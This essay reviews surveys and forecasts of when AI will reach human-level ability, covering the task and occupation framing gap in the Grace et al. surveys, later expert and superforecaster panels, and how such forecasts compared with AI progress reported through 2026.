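In most surveys, respondents estimate a date instead of a percentage. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked about human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour arrives when unaided machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, they told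 respondents to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

The combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the 69-year gap almost certainly comes from how the questions were asked. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 round with 352 researchers, also found much later dates for occupations than for tasks, with even odds of full automation after 122 years.

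Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. Before answering the question about full automation, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that are easy to overlook when the question is about "every task". Also, only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents most often named "computer and mathematical" jobs as likely to be among the last automated, but AI has since advanced fastest in that category.

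A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and the typical answer was 17 years away. The other half gave the probability that it would exist by certain fixed years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

The peer-reviewed version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, adds a third estimate based on Hanson's method. Respondents' estimates of how far their own areas had come implied that human-level AI was a median of 19 years away, compared with 24 years from the same group's answers about all tasks and 93 from their answers about all occupations. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations and showing how widely individuals differ. That is more honest than quoting 2047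 alone, but it can't show which answer respondents would keep if someone pointed out the conflict between them.

### What researchers think drove progress

The 2023 survey also asked what had caused the progress so far. Respondents estimated how much less progress there would have been if the past decade had seen only half as much of one of five inputs: researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms. They thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced progress the most, and halving researchers' effort or algorithmic progress the least.

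The differences between the inputs were fairly small, and Grace and colleagues take this as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause. The evidence is weak, partly because unexpectedly many people answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some had misunderstood the question. The question also asks respondents to imagine progress with less of one input, but the inputs interact. Funding buys computers, and cheaper computers let researchers try more algorithms. A respondent who takes these effects into account will give more credit to funding than one who doesn't, even if they agree about what happened.

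### Surveys since 2025

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 AI researchers. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% of them thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. In Stuart Dreyfus's analogy, they thought the field was climbing a tree to reach the moon. But their answers don't show how far away they thought AGI was, since a researcher could doubt that scaling is enough and still believe that AGI is five years away and needs one more idea. Their prediction is also hard to check, because people disagree about whether later reasoning models and agents count as the "current approaches" of early 2025.

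The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how a panel of AI experts answered a more precise question in April and May 2026. The question defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

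The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century, so quoting it as even odds of AGI by 2050 would be a mistake. Including that chance moves the point of even odds to roughly 2057, interpolating between the panel's figures. The forecast also concerns what panellists will say, so panellists who were slow to agree could delay the date without any delay in AI.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) compared US adults with the staff of Anthropic, where the research took place. It found that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The staff see new models early and have a reason to believe in their employer's product, but they also do different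 work. Among those who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the adults reported that it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less. People whose own jobs have changed that much may reasonably think AGI is close, but they may be wrong about how soon AI will change other people's jobs as much.

Some estimates are shorter still. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

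### How the forecasts have done

Forecasts of milestones on the way to AGI are easier to score before AGI arrives than estimates of the remaining distance. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that when over a thousand researchers answered again in December 2024, their median was about 2054.

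In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations. In November Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, solved another by proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. A computer checked every step, as the Lean and Mathlib communities confirm in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided Claude for part of the way, so a strict reader might not give the AI sole credit for the proof.

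The error is even larger than it looks because the survey defined a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year if it chose to. A problem that a laboratory solved in November 2026 may therefore have been feasible by November 2025, about two years after researchers predicted it would take 27. Todd did little better, giving such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

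The table compares other forecasts with events.

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| An 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | Median expert, spring 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| $90 billion a year in revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
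| No large effect on GDP or employment yet | Most forecasters | Correct, according to Todd |

Most of the errors were underestimates of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also mentions that both groups underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. Todd finds that only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. He traces some of his own errors to treating a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as small, when on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

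One group did better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the people who took its survey at the start of 2025 were about right on benchmarks, though too low on revenue. Their median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the typical respondent as a junior AI professional with views common in the AI safety community. Their success is a reason to take their sense of the current pace seriously. It is much weaker evidence for their 2030 date, because people can judge the pace correctly and still misjudge how much progress remains.

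Forecasters who extrapolate time horizons have to choose that distance explicitly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Over ten doublings, that shortens the forecast by 15 months. Another reason was that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, without any change in what AI can do. He lowered it because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so the change was not arbitrary, but it shows that the requirement can be lowered as well as raised.

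The order of the milestones has been as hard to predict as the dates. Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem last, ten years after it could install the electrical wiring in a new house. The proofs of 2026 don't mean that AI has completed the other 38 tasks, because the tasks don't have to be completed in order, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is no evidence that a robot can wire a house.
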